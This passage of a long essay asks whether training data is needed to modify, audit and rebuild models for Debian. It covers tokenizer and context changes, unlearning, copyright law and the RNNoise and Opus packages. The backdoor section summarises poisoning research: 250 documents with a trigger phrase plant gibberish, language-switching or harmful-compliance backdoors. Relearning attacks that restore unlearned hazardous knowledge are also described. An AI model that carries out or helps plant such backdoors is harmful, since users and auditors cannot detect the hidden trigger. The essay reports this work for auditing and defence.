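Their averages for Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili were weaker. A smaller Gemma model kept about 95% of its score on comprehension and knowledge tests but only 57% on tests that required it to write. For Qwen 3 4B, a Chinese open-weight model, the figures were 88% and 67%. The method also can't give a model knowledge that its teacher lacks. Qwen was already poor at Swahili, and a better Swahili tokenizer did not fix that. Zhou's own example, a new tokenizer for a new language, therefore involves both replacing the tokenizer and training the model on a lot of text in that language. That text is also new data.

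Skipping the training works less well. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) builds each new embedding from the embeddings of a few tokens that both vocabularies share. It reports that earlier training-free methods can cause large losses in question answering and reasoning, especially when the two tokenizers split numbers differently. In Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl's Ukrainian experiment, the training-free methods they tried kept at most about 16% of the original score on writing tasks.

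The most drastic tokenizer change is to drop the conventional tokenizer and have the model read single bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. They kept the main part of the network, trained new components to translate between bytes and the units it already used, and then trained everything together on 39.3 billion tokens. The score on spelling and other character-level tasks rose from 56.0 to 75.1, helped by some exercises written for the purpose, while the mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 48.9. The researchers attribute most of the losses to continued training in general rather than to the switch to bytes.

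This result is weaker evidence that weights are enough than it looks, because the team drew its text from Olmo 3's own training mix. Nobody outside the developer could do that with Gemma. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), however, presents a way to convert a model to bytes by training the new version to match the old one's predictions. The old model can score any text, so in principle such methods don't require the original training data.

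The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is easier to extend. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with the position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. In text longer than the training length, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. A common remedy, YaRN, slows some of the rotations so that a window of length L stretches to s · L. It adds no weights that need training, as *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) explains.

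Stretching a model's context window without further training is not enough for it to use the added text. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with YaRN and no further training behaved much as if the text had been cut off at the old limit. It still wrote fluently but could not retrieve facts from beyond that point.

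Further training can extend a model's context window with good results. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, extended the window of Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data Meta has not published, from 128,000 tokens to one, two and four million. They trained each version on a billion tokens of other text, which took between 5 and 13 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 processors, and then on instructions for half an hour. All three versions found a hidden number in every test, at every length up to their limits. Their averages on ordinary benchmarks were 62.47, 61.06 and 60.95, against 61.45 for the original. On one long-text benchmark they did slightly worse than the original at lengths it could already handle. Few volunteers have 256 such processors, but having Meta's data would not have reduced the computation needed.

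Gelberg and colleagues removed the position encoding from finished models and briefly retrained them. They retrained SmolLM, a small model, with its original data and settings. It regained over 95% of its performance within 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original training, and then handled long texts better than it did with YaRN. They also converted Llama 2 7B, using 20 billion tokens, and it averaged 26.08 on long-document tasks, compared with 19.14 using YaRN. Meta never released Llama 2's training data, so the original data can't be essential to the conversion.

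Architecture was probably Zhou's best example in April 2025, but it is now much weaker. In a standard language model, the computation for each token uses all the earlier tokens through a step called attention, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers with linear attention in two finished models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. They first trained each new layer to imitate the one it replaced, then trained the whole model to match the original's predictions on public text. Finally, they had the new model generate text and used the original's score for every token to train the new model to recover from its own mistakes.

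After 3 billion tokens of training, the converted models kept 87–94% of the originals' performance on common-sense questions, 83–93% on mathematics, and all of it on finding facts in long texts, where the best earlier method kept 68% of its original's performance. These scores may miss some losses. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion may weaken a model's instruction-following and the safety behaviour it learned late in training, and calls this a shortcoming of all existing methods of this type.

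All four of Zhou's changes are therefore possible without the original data, with some loss of quality. In most of these experiments, the finished model made up for the missing data by acting as a teacher, so the converted model also inherits whatever the teacher learned, including things someone might want to remove.

### Removing what a model has learned

Suppose someone who contributed 50 of the digit reader's scans withdraws permission. The author can delete those scans and run the training program again to produce new weights that don't depend on them. A Debian maintainer who has only the weights can't remove the scans' effect, because each scan was used in 20 of the 12,000 updates, and every later update started from weights that the scan had already changed.

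Zhou gave a similar example, in which copyrighted text gets into a training set by accident. It is simple to delete the text from the data but not to remove its influence from "a pile of vectors and matrices".

Machine unlearning tries to do this without full retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

f_unlearn = U(f_base, D_forget, D_retain)

Unlearning requires some data as well as the weights. The unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model, a set of examples to forget and a set to retain, and adjusts the weights. A publisher who objects to a model that recites a novel can supply the novel, but a distributor who doesn't know what the model was trained on can't tell which examples to put in the set to forget.

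Researchers test unlearning with a relearning attack, in which they briefly fine-tune the adjusted model and check whether the forgotten material returns. It often does. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B, retrained the resulting models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten material, and most recovered some of it even when retrained on harmless data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used questions on hazardous biology and computer security. A few samples of forgotten or related material brought the knowledge back completely, and samples from one subject revived knowledge of the other.

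In *Beyond Forgetting*, irrelevant samples did not restore any forgotten content. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data can restore it and attributes this to syntax, so sentences structured like the forgotten ones may be enough even when their subject is different. If so, a user could accidentally undo an unlearning patch while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

A good score immediately after unlearning is weak evidence of how long the unlearning will last. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 on one such test, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.828. Both methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forgotten data.

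That last kind of test is too harsh, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn from it. *Erase or Hide?* avoids this problem by testing on items left out of the retraining. *UNO* (2025) instead compares image generators that had unlearned a class with ones retrained from scratch without it. After a brief attack, every unlearned model of celebrity faces produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained model did. The result was the reverse for handwritten digits. Each figure comes from a single run, but the digit result suggests that unlearning may work better for small, simple models, which are also the easiest to retrain.

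Some unlearning methods resist attempts to retrain the forgotten information into the model. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), an image-and-text model answered 29.3% of questions about forgotten images correctly, and only 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of those images. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced how much forgotten information language models recovered, even compared with a rival method that had initially removed it equally well.

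Recovery depends on the strength of the attack, so there is no general recovery rate. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses a deliberately limited attack, with 50 documents and at most 500 updates. It acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and therefore claims only to rank the methods. Deleting the data and retraining remains the only approach discussed here whose result doesn't depend on how hard someone tries to reverse it.

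This is the strongest technical point in favour of demanding the data, though its practical value shrinks as models grow and retraining becomes unaffordable.

Zhou also worried that, without the training data, a security patch would be a binary difference between two weights files that only the original author could understand. Zhou was right about reviewing patches, because a maintainer can see which numbers changed but not what else the model now does differently. But anyone can make a patch by fine-tuning the model to correct a fault, so Zhou was too pessimistic on that point. Patches would be easier to review if their makers published the fine-tuning data, which is usually far smaller than the original set.

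### Looking for bias, copied text and backdoors

Some inspection needs only the weights and a set of test inputs. A reviewer can check whether a model that sorts job applications treats women differently by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Such tests can be more informative than the training data, because a reviewer can't tell from a skewed dataset how strongly the finished model will reproduce the skew. But the tests reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for, and they don't explain why those faults occur.

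A reviewer who has only the weights can test for copied text by giving the model the opening lines of a GPL program and checking whether it continues with the rest. A long exact match is good evidence of copying, so Zhou went slightly too far in writing that without the data nobody can study whether a model makes use of GPL-licensed code. A failure to match proves very little, because a different prompt might have worked. With the training data, the reviewer can search for the program directly and settle whether it was there, but only the model's output can show whether the model will reproduce it.

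The hardest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it. The product-praising model that Allbery worried about could contain one. Allbery noted that free software lets people put advertising in a program but also lets everyone else take it out. A backdoor would make the advertising harder to remove because it would be harder to find.

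*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) shows how little data an attacker needs. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. This gave 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they trained each with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

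Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model to produce normal text until the trigger appeared, then gibberish. The team compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

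An attack using 100 poisoned training documents failed, but one using 250 succeeded at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

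The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These backdoors are simple, and making a model produce gibberish would not help anyone sell products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors in their first 72 models would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. A distributor with only the weights could try this as a precaution, but would not know whether the model had contained a backdoor.

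The study both strengthens and weakens the argument about source. It makes Allbery's worry more realistic, because anyone who can get 250 pages into a web crawl might plant something, even without the developer's knowledge. But it also shows how hard the data would be to audit. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer of the largest training set would be looking for one document in about 620,000. A program could probably find random tokens, which stand out, but a run of flattering product reviews would be much less conspicuous. Souly and colleagues also mention an attack that teaches a model a secret response without including it anywhere in the training data, so filtering the data can't be a complete defence.

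Allbery is right that the data at least makes it possible to search for a backdoor. Reviewers can search the data as well as the weights, and once someone has found a backdoor, they can use the data to trace where it came from. This helps only if the published data is what the developer really used, which a reviewer can't confirm without rebuilding the model.

### Where developers start

People who adapt models mostly seem to start from finished weights. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of ready-made low-rank add-ons on the model-sharing websites Hugging Face and Civitai. One reason is that add-ons save storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 gigabytes as one base model with 100 add-ons, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies. The number of add-ons is an imperfect guide to what developers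 prefer, though, because many developers have no access to the training data and had to start from the weights.

The choices of researchers who had access to more than the weights are stronger evidence. Minixhofer and colleagues started from Olmo's finished weights, and Gelberg and colleagues from SmolLM's, but both teams also used the original training data for further training. For their German backdoor, Souly and colleagues wanted to resume a model's training from the middle and change what came next. They chose Pythia, a family of models whose developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. They could not have run that experiment on Llama. Even for large models, then, developers with a free choice use the weights together with other items on the reviewer's list.

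| Change or inspection | What it takes | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to a new task or subject | Weights and new data | Well; low-rank adaptation roughly matches full fine-tuning |
| New tokenizer | Weights and text in the target language | Nearly full recovery in Ukrainian, clear losses in some other languages |
| Reading bytes instead of tokens | Weights and a large body of text; *Bolmo* used the original mix | Better at spelling, worse at mathematics |
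| Longer context window | Weights and long documents | Well, with little loss elsewhere |
| No position encoding | Weights and further text | Well; better than YaRN on long texts |
| New attention layers | Weights, public text and prompts | 83–100% of the original's performance, depending on the task |
| Unlearning | Weights, examples to forget and usually examples to keep | Brief retraining often restores the material |
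| Certain removal of a document | Original data and a training program | Complete, for those who can afford to retrain |
| Different training from a midpoint | Checkpoints, training program and its saved state, and data | Well, where developers publish all of these |
| Tests for bias | Weights and test inputs | Finds only the faults that someone tests for |
| Search for copied text | Weights to show copying; original data to rule it out | Conclusive only with the data |
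| Search for a backdoor | Weights for testing; original data for searching and tracing | Difficult either way, harder without the data |

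## Whether the training data can be supplied

Some of these jobs, such as removing one contributor's scans with certainty or ruling out that a program was copied, require the original training data. A distribution that wants its users to be able to do these jobs has to find out whether anyone can supply the data to them. Copyright, privacy and a lack of disk space can each prevent this.

People who want a model to come with its data may have any of four arrangements in mind. For the digit reader they would be:

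- Debian keeps the 60,000 scans in its own archive under a free licence.
- A university publishes the scans on its website under a free licence, and the package contains a link to them.
- Anyone can download the scans from the website, but nobody has given permission to republish them.
- The scans stay private, and the author describes how many there are, who wrote the digits and how the cleaning script chose them.

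A user can retrain the model if the scans are available for download, whatever their licence. But Debian can copy the scans to its own servers only if the licence allows it, and without that copy, users lose access to the data if the website closes. A good description of a private dataset helps someone who wants to collect similar scans, but users can't check the original scans for mislabelled digits.

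Debian's rules seem to demand the strictest arrangement if the training data counts as source. In *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?*, posted to a Debian mailing list, Gerardo concluded that if a training set is part of the source and the program is in main, Debian must host the data rather than link to it, though not necessarily as a package. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI is looser, and accepts detailed "data information" where developers can't share the data.

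### Lawful to train on, unlawful to republish

A developer may have the right to train on a text that others have no right to republish. In the European Union, the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining, whatever the purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out.

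Both exceptions concern copies made for data mining. Making a work available to the public is a separate right under an older directive, so someone who puts a corpus of news articles on a download server needs permission for that too. A participant in the Debian thread *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) argued that training on copyrighted material is legal in Europe, but that Debian would break the law if it redistributed that material. The participant was answering Thorsten Glaser, who wanted models to come from lawful sources and denied that the exceptions cover generative models at all.

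*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) examines how this affects European developers. The study, published in June for the think tank Open Future and its partners, draws on eight interviews with people from projects that build open models or collect data for them. One example is HPLT, which spent 6 million euros cleaning web text and produced 50 terabytes in 200 languages. Because it is unclear whether HPLT may share the result, other researchers have to clean the same web pages again.

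Article 3 allows researchers to keep their copies, including to verify results. One interviewee hoped this would justify publishing data so that others could replicate a model, but lawyers called the clause too weak. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, Article 4 has no verification clause and doesn't let developers keep the data once the mining ends.

Most of the research institutions in the study that train on copyrighted web text nevertheless follow Article 4. Some want to protect their reputations by respecting opt-outs. Others think they can't use the research exception because companies will be allowed to use the finished model. Every free software licence must permit commercial use, so deciding to release free weights can push a developer towards Article 4, which requires deleting the data. An author whom reviewers suspect of deleting a dataset to avoid publishing it may therefore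 have been legally required to delete it.

The study recommends a new statutory right for scientific institutions to host and republish training sets for peer review, evaluation and validation. This right would help with auditing but would help Debian little, because a corpus that people may share only for research fails point 6 of the DFSG, which prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour.

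In the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, referred from Budapest, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. The opinion found no evidence that Google trained on the company's articles, and concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

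*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as involving reproduction of the works, but warns that some of its views on training are provisional. On the mining exception, it finds neither a conflict with the works' normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to rightholders, which favours developers. Even if the Court adopted all of this, the ruling would concern copies made for training, and a software distribution would still need permission to give the articles to its users.

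On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit association that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset. The case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the court applied the research exception and that an appeal is pending at the Federal Court of Justice. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) notes that LAION's dataset provides links to the images, so the ruling seems to help people who publish similar datasets but gives little support to someone who wants to host the images.

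A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court regarded the memorised lyrics as a reproduction inside the trained model and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. On that reasoning, Debian could infringe copyright by distributing a model's weights, even if it kept its archive small by leaving out the training data.

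American law has no comparable exception and relies on fair use, which courts judge case by case. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) reads two 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, as suggesting that training generative models may be fair use, but not as broadly protecting people who acquire or retain the works unlawfully. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) notes that neither ruling binds other courts and that a third case, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, went to appeal. The appeal court heard argument on 11 June 2026, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026). One issue is whether fair use protects ROSS's internal use of short summaries of court decisions as training data. A win for ROSS would be important to AI companies, but a free software distribution would give the training data to others, which is not internal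 use.

### Personal and medical data

When training data is about people, permission to publish it has to come from them rather than from the copyright holder. A patient may let a hospital train a tumour detector on a scan without wanting the scan made public. A free licence would let anyone use the scan for any purpose, and once mirrors had copied it, the patient could not realistically withdraw consent. Deleting the patient's name may not make the scan anonymous, since a scan of a head also records the shape of the face.

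Yet medicine is one of the fields where outsiders have the best reasons to want the data. In the talk *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, Debian developer Pappacoda (2025) quoted Arian Ott on a model that found a previously unknown biomarker associated with cancer. Ott thought nobody could have verified the finding without the underlying dataset. That is a good argument for access to the data, but not necessarily for publishing it. A hospital can let vetted researchers check the finding by examining the scans on its own computers, without releasing them to the public. Such a model could be trustworthy and still fail any source test that requires the data.

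Models trained on less sensitive data have a milder version of the problem. Speech datasets contain recognisable voices, and a Creative Commons licence covers the copyright in a recording but does not settle every right the speaker may have under privacy law. People who recorded sentences for a public speech collection at least expected strangers to hear them, so audio software is a more promising test case than medical software.

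### RNNoise and Opus

RNNoise is a small library that removes background noise from speech with a neural network. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, and programs such as the voice chat client Mumble use it. In January 2021, Reinholdtsen (2021) asked in *Bug#980839* for someone to package it for Debian, because a VLC media player module needed it.

RNNoise's code had a free BSD licence, but the public could not get all of the training data. Nicholas Guriev asked in *RNNoise's model and DFSG* whether the unchanged model could go into Debian main, and pointed out that some Debian packages already contained the model's weights. Nobody answered. Guriev removed RNNoise from the libtgowt package and asked again in October 2021. Landry (2021) replied in *RNNoise's model and DFSG* and suggested the usual preferred-form test, so Guriev had to work out what RNNoise's creator would start from to improve the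 model.

Other distributions added RNNoise without waiting. Neidhardt (2020) had already submitted a patch adding it to Guix, and the Guix tracker marks the patch as done. Fedora's *rnnoise* shows that Fedora 40 shipped a snapshot from March 2021.

Upstream eventually solved the problem by retraining on different data. The release note for *RNNoise version 0.2* states that the distributed models now come from "only publicly available datasets". *Debian & libre machine learning models?* (Wise, 2024), an April 2024 message to Debian's AI list, reported that RNNoise had become a libre model, with training code and data that anyone could download under free licences. Wise expected the size of the data and the computing time to still make such models hard to integrate, and asked whether Debian's Deep Learning Team had a plan.

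Debian's *rnnoise 0.2+ds-1* (2026) is the review page for a package that Talha Can Havadar uploaded in July 2026. Upstream's build script normally downloads the weights, but Debian's build machines work offline, so Havadar copied the weights into the source archive as generated C files. The package also includes the training scripts but not the datasets, which it describes only as publicly available, a weaker claim than Wise's. Building the package requires ordinary tools such as autoconf and libtool but no machine-learning library, so the build compiles the existing weights and doesn't train the model.

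The DFSG Team accepted rnnoise into main on 13 July, five and a half years after Reinholdtsen's request (Debian, *News for package rnnoise*, 2026). The review page has no final comment, so it is unclear whether the reviewer considered the C files source or thought public data elsewhere was enough. Gerardo's reading of the rules would have kept the package out if the data counted as source.

A similar case had come up in March 2024, when IOhannes, a maintainer of Debian's package for Opus, sent the AI list a message titled *ML-policy in action?*. Opus is a widely used audio codec (software that compresses sound for calls and streaming). Version 1.5.1 included neural networks, which were new to the package. Upstream's repository held the training code and links to datasets, but the release used for the Debian package contained only C files with the finished weights. IOhannes checked every dataset,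 found that all had free Creative Commons licences (CC BY or CC BY-SA), and estimated their compressed size at 80 gigabytes.

IOhannes therefore thought the package was free, but had one reservation because someone from upstream had said vaguely in a chat that the data might need to be assembled by hand. IOhannes also wanted to follow the Deep Learning Team's draft policy, which has rules for reproducing a model and fetching external data, and searched Debian's code for a package to copy from, but found none that used either rule.

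A copy of upstream's list on shithub's *opus* makes the reservation look reasonable. The list links to 57 archives of recorded speech, in languages from Sinhala to Yoruba, and includes a warning that the recordings typically need resampling. It describes them as data that "can be used" to train two of the networks, so it is not quite a record of what upstream used. The package also contains weights for other networks, including ones that improve speech at low bitrates.

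The case ended when Debian released Opus 1.5.1-1 on 24 June 2024 with the neural features enabled and a clarification about machine learning in the package's notes (Debian, 2024). According to Debian's *News for package opus*, a slightly later version entered the testing distribution on 6 July, and Debian's *opus* lists that version in the stable release, in main. The source package is about 24 megabytes, less than a three-thousandth of the size of the training data. Debian's *Index of /data/main/o/opus/1.5.2-2/dnn* lists the generated weights but not upstream's folder of training code. Opus therefore supplied less than RNNoise did, yet it got into main two years earlier.

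Opus contained a neural network long before anyone raised the question. Its changelog lists a network for telling speech from music in May 2018, and retrained weights in December of that year.

Debian has treated at least one program more strictly. OSCAR4 finds chemical names in scientific texts, and its upstream release includes trained models. Debian leaves those models out of its package, citing the DFSG and the Deep Learning Team's policy, because one model came from "unknown training data". The three packages suggest that maintainers check whether the data is known and public but don't require it to be in the archive. But three packages from different maintainers don't establish a rule, and reviewers published no explanation for accepting the other two.

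### Openly licensed text

Tens of gigabytes of data can be enough to train a speech model, but a language model needs terabytes of text. Until recently, it was doubtful whether anyone could train a useful language model without copyrighted web pages.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and encyclopedias. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Comma shows that free data can produce a working language model, but it doesn't show that free data can produce a competitive one today,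 because those Llama models date from 2023.

Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens, takes the same approach with more emphasis on languages other than English. The French company Pleias builds models from it and publishes the data, the training program and the weights. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that Pleias wants to set a precedent for fully open models even if they are less capable than proprietary ones. Pleias also sees an advantage in not having to spend money on copyright vetting, which lets it limit its checks to filtering and removing duplicates.

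That may be a little optimistic, because the licence label on a document can be wrong. People upload other people's work under licences they have no right to grant. The Dutch project GPT-NL took only pages with a declared CC0 or CC BY licence from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and still had to check for mistakes by hand. On some pages the licence applied to a picture and not to the text.

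GPT-NL also left out Wikipedia, although nobody on the project expected an objection. Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence requires derivative works to carry the same licence, and the project could not tell whether a trained model is a derivative of its data. Drabczyk and Tarkowski call this a significant downgrade to the dataset. Opus, by contrast, used speech under CC BY-SA to train weights that it distributes under a BSD licence. If a court decided that weights derive from their data, the licence on the Opus weights might have to change, but Debian could probably keep them, because CC BY-SA is also a free licence. The consequences would be worse for GPT-NL if it had used Wikipedia, because it sells commercial licences to its model. GPT-NL's weights are therefore not free, even though the project sourced its data unusually carefully.

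Many models described as fully open were not trained only on free text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so Minixhofer and colleagues could reuse it. The institute applies an open licence to the collection, but it can't license web pages that other people wrote. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions with up to 70 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. Its developers removed material from websites that had opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl, and published the scripts that prepare the data.

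These models are as good as Comma for auditing and retraining, but not for a distribution that wants to pass the data on. Nobody who wrote the web pages in Olmo's corpus gave Debian's users permission to copy, change and sell them. A website owner's failure to opt out might make training lawful in Europe, but it isn't a free licence. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, has also promised to publish its data, and trains only on crawled web text and automatic translations of it. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, the consortium has more legal doubts about sharing and keeping the data than about training on it.

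A rule that accepted only free data would therefore exclude some of the most transparent models available, along with the secretive ones. The developer who opened the thread *A Different Take on AI* (2025) feared more broadly that too much attention to data would help large companies and force individuals and small contributors out of free software. Some evidence supports this. The Polish project PLLUM needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and one interviewee in the Open Future study said that searching websites' terms for opt-outs would use up a significant part of the project's computing budget. But a volunteer can download the Common Pile without negotiating with anyone, and such shared collections weaken the developer's argument for every kind of model they are good enough to train.

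### Data from programs, facts and other models

Training data is easier to supply for a program that learns a game by playing against itself than for most other models. Suppose a developer of a free board game has the program play a million games, starting from a random network, and trains it on the results. The developer holds whatever rights exist in the records, and no one's privacy is at stake. The archive doesn't need to store gigabytes of positions if it has the code that generates them, which could be only a few thousand lines.

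Regenerating training data works only if everything that produced it is free. An author who trains a walking robot in a proprietary physics simulator can publish the recorded movements, but users can't generate more without the simulator, and Debian couldn't run it during a build. If the first games in a self-play dataset came from another engine's network, someone who wants the complete history needs that network too. The Stockfish chess engine credits the free Leela Chess Zero project for its networks' training data, which has an open database licence, so at least the rights to the data are clear.

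Some data has no licence because it may not need one. A list of dice rolls or game positions, for instance, may contain nothing that copyright protects. Zacchiroli expected this to be more common with training data than with source code, and thought the backgammon data behind gnubg was very probably an example. Debian's reviewers can decide once that the MIT licence is free and apply the answer to thousands of packages, but they would have to judge each collection of unlicensed facts separately, which Zacchiroli warned would scale much less well. This is harder in Europe, where a separate database right can protect a collection that took substantial investment, even if the individual facts are free to use.

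Training text written by another model raises the same doubt about copyright, and also the question of whether that text legally derives from the other model's training data. Zacchiroli reported in April 2025 that most of the free software legal scholars he had spoken to considered purely machine-generated works uncopyrightable, at least in the United States, though no court had tested the theory. They made exceptions for users who contribute significant creativity, who may own the copyright in the result, and for output that repeats a training text word for word, which is still a copy of that text. Zacchiroli advised Debian not to base its vote on the claim that a language model's output generally derives from its training data in the legal sense. Debian could still treat it that way as a matter of policy.

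If that theory is right, a collection of machine-written stories can be free even though the model that wrote them is not, just as a photograph can be free when the camera runs proprietary software. Anyone can read the stories, correct them and train on the corrected version, so the text could reasonably count as source. The camera comparison is weaker for a user who wants to know why the stories are as they are, because any bias or hidden advertising in them came from a model that nobody outside the company can examine. AI companies often forbid customers to train competing models on the output, but that term is part of a contract with the customer and doesn't obviously bind a stranger who later downloads the text.

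Synthetic text is too common for reviewers to treat as a rare exception. OpenEuroLLM needed another 100 billion words for each of its smaller languages and got them by machine translation. To enforce a ban on data from non-free models, reviewers would have to find out which translation program each developer used, and often what data that program was trained on.

Weights from another model leave a more serious gap than text does, because nobody can read them. The Slovenian project GAMS starts from a base model trained mostly on English and continues training it on Slovene. Its developers have committed to publishing their parameters, code and pipelines. Even if they also published every Slovene document, users would have only the last part of the training data, and searching it would not reveal a backdoor already in the base model. The same is true of a small model trained to imitate a large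 one, although its developer can at least publish the large model's answers.

### Room in the archive

Some datasets that have no legal problems are still too large to supply. For comparison, Pappacoda put Debian's largest package at one gigabyte in November 2025.

| Training data | Size | Multiple of Debian's largest package |
|---|---|---|
| Digit reader's scans | 47 MB | 0.05 |
| TinyStories, short stories for small language models | about 2 GB | 2 |
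| Original dataset for GPT-2, a 2019 language model | 40 GB | 40 |
| Speech recordings for Opus | about 80 GB | 80 |
| Common Pile | 8 TB | 8,000 |
| HPLT's cleaned web text | 50 TB | 50,000 |

A full Debian mirror, with packages for every type of processor, takes up a few terabytes. The Common Pile alone would take up more space than the rest of Debian, and the organisations that donate mirror space would have to store it for the few users who want to train a language model. TinyStories would fit comfortably, which is why Pappacoda mentioned it as a reason not to rule out language models forever. But OpenAI's proprietary models generated the stories, and some developers would reject a dataset with that origin.

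Debian could keep large datasets off the ordinary mirrors. Gerardo proposed putting each dataset in its own source package, in a special section that mirrors may choose not to host, and splitting the biggest into pieces in case the archive tools fail on very large files. Zacchiroli had asked in the same exchange about a separate hosting service. For the 80 gigabytes behind Opus, either option would be a modest expense. The difficulty is organisational, because somebody has to run the service and decide which datasets to host.

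Developers have asked about supplying training data several times, with little progress. In *Training and large data sets?*, Verhelst (2021) was packaging the voice assistant Mycroft, whose speech synthesiser can learn from most free collections of recorded speech, and asked what Debian had for such work before approaching its system administrators. Verhelst got no answer to the first message and had to send a reminder. In January 2025, a developer working on llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, wrote in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025) that the archive apparently had no models to test it with, and that Debian would need to clarify who would host them. The weights would take up significant disk space and bandwidth even without the data.

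## Whether a model can be rebuilt from its data and code

Hosting the 80 gigabytes of training data behind Opus would not necessarily let users reproduce the weights in the package. Debian compiles its programs from source on its own machines, so the obvious extension would be to train models there too. Training would take seconds for the digit reader but years of GPU time for a language model of moderate size, and even then the new weights would probably differ from the ones upstream published.

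### Why distributions rebuild packages

Anyone can read the source code of a free program, but most people install a compiled copy and can't tell whether it came from that source. Reproducible Builds, a project that works on this problem, points out that this makes build machines attractive targets. An attacker who alters the compiled files leaves the source untouched, so neither the developers nor the users notice. The project also cites a leaked abstract of a talk at a 2012 CIA conference. The abstract described a modified version of Xcode, Apple's development software, that could insert spyware into every app a developer compiled with it.

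A distribution that compiles programs itself needn't trust each author's binaries, but its users have to trust the distribution's machines. Reproducible builds let outsiders check those machines. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the result. If three independent rebuilders get the same file and Debian's server has a different one, something is wrong with Debian's copy.

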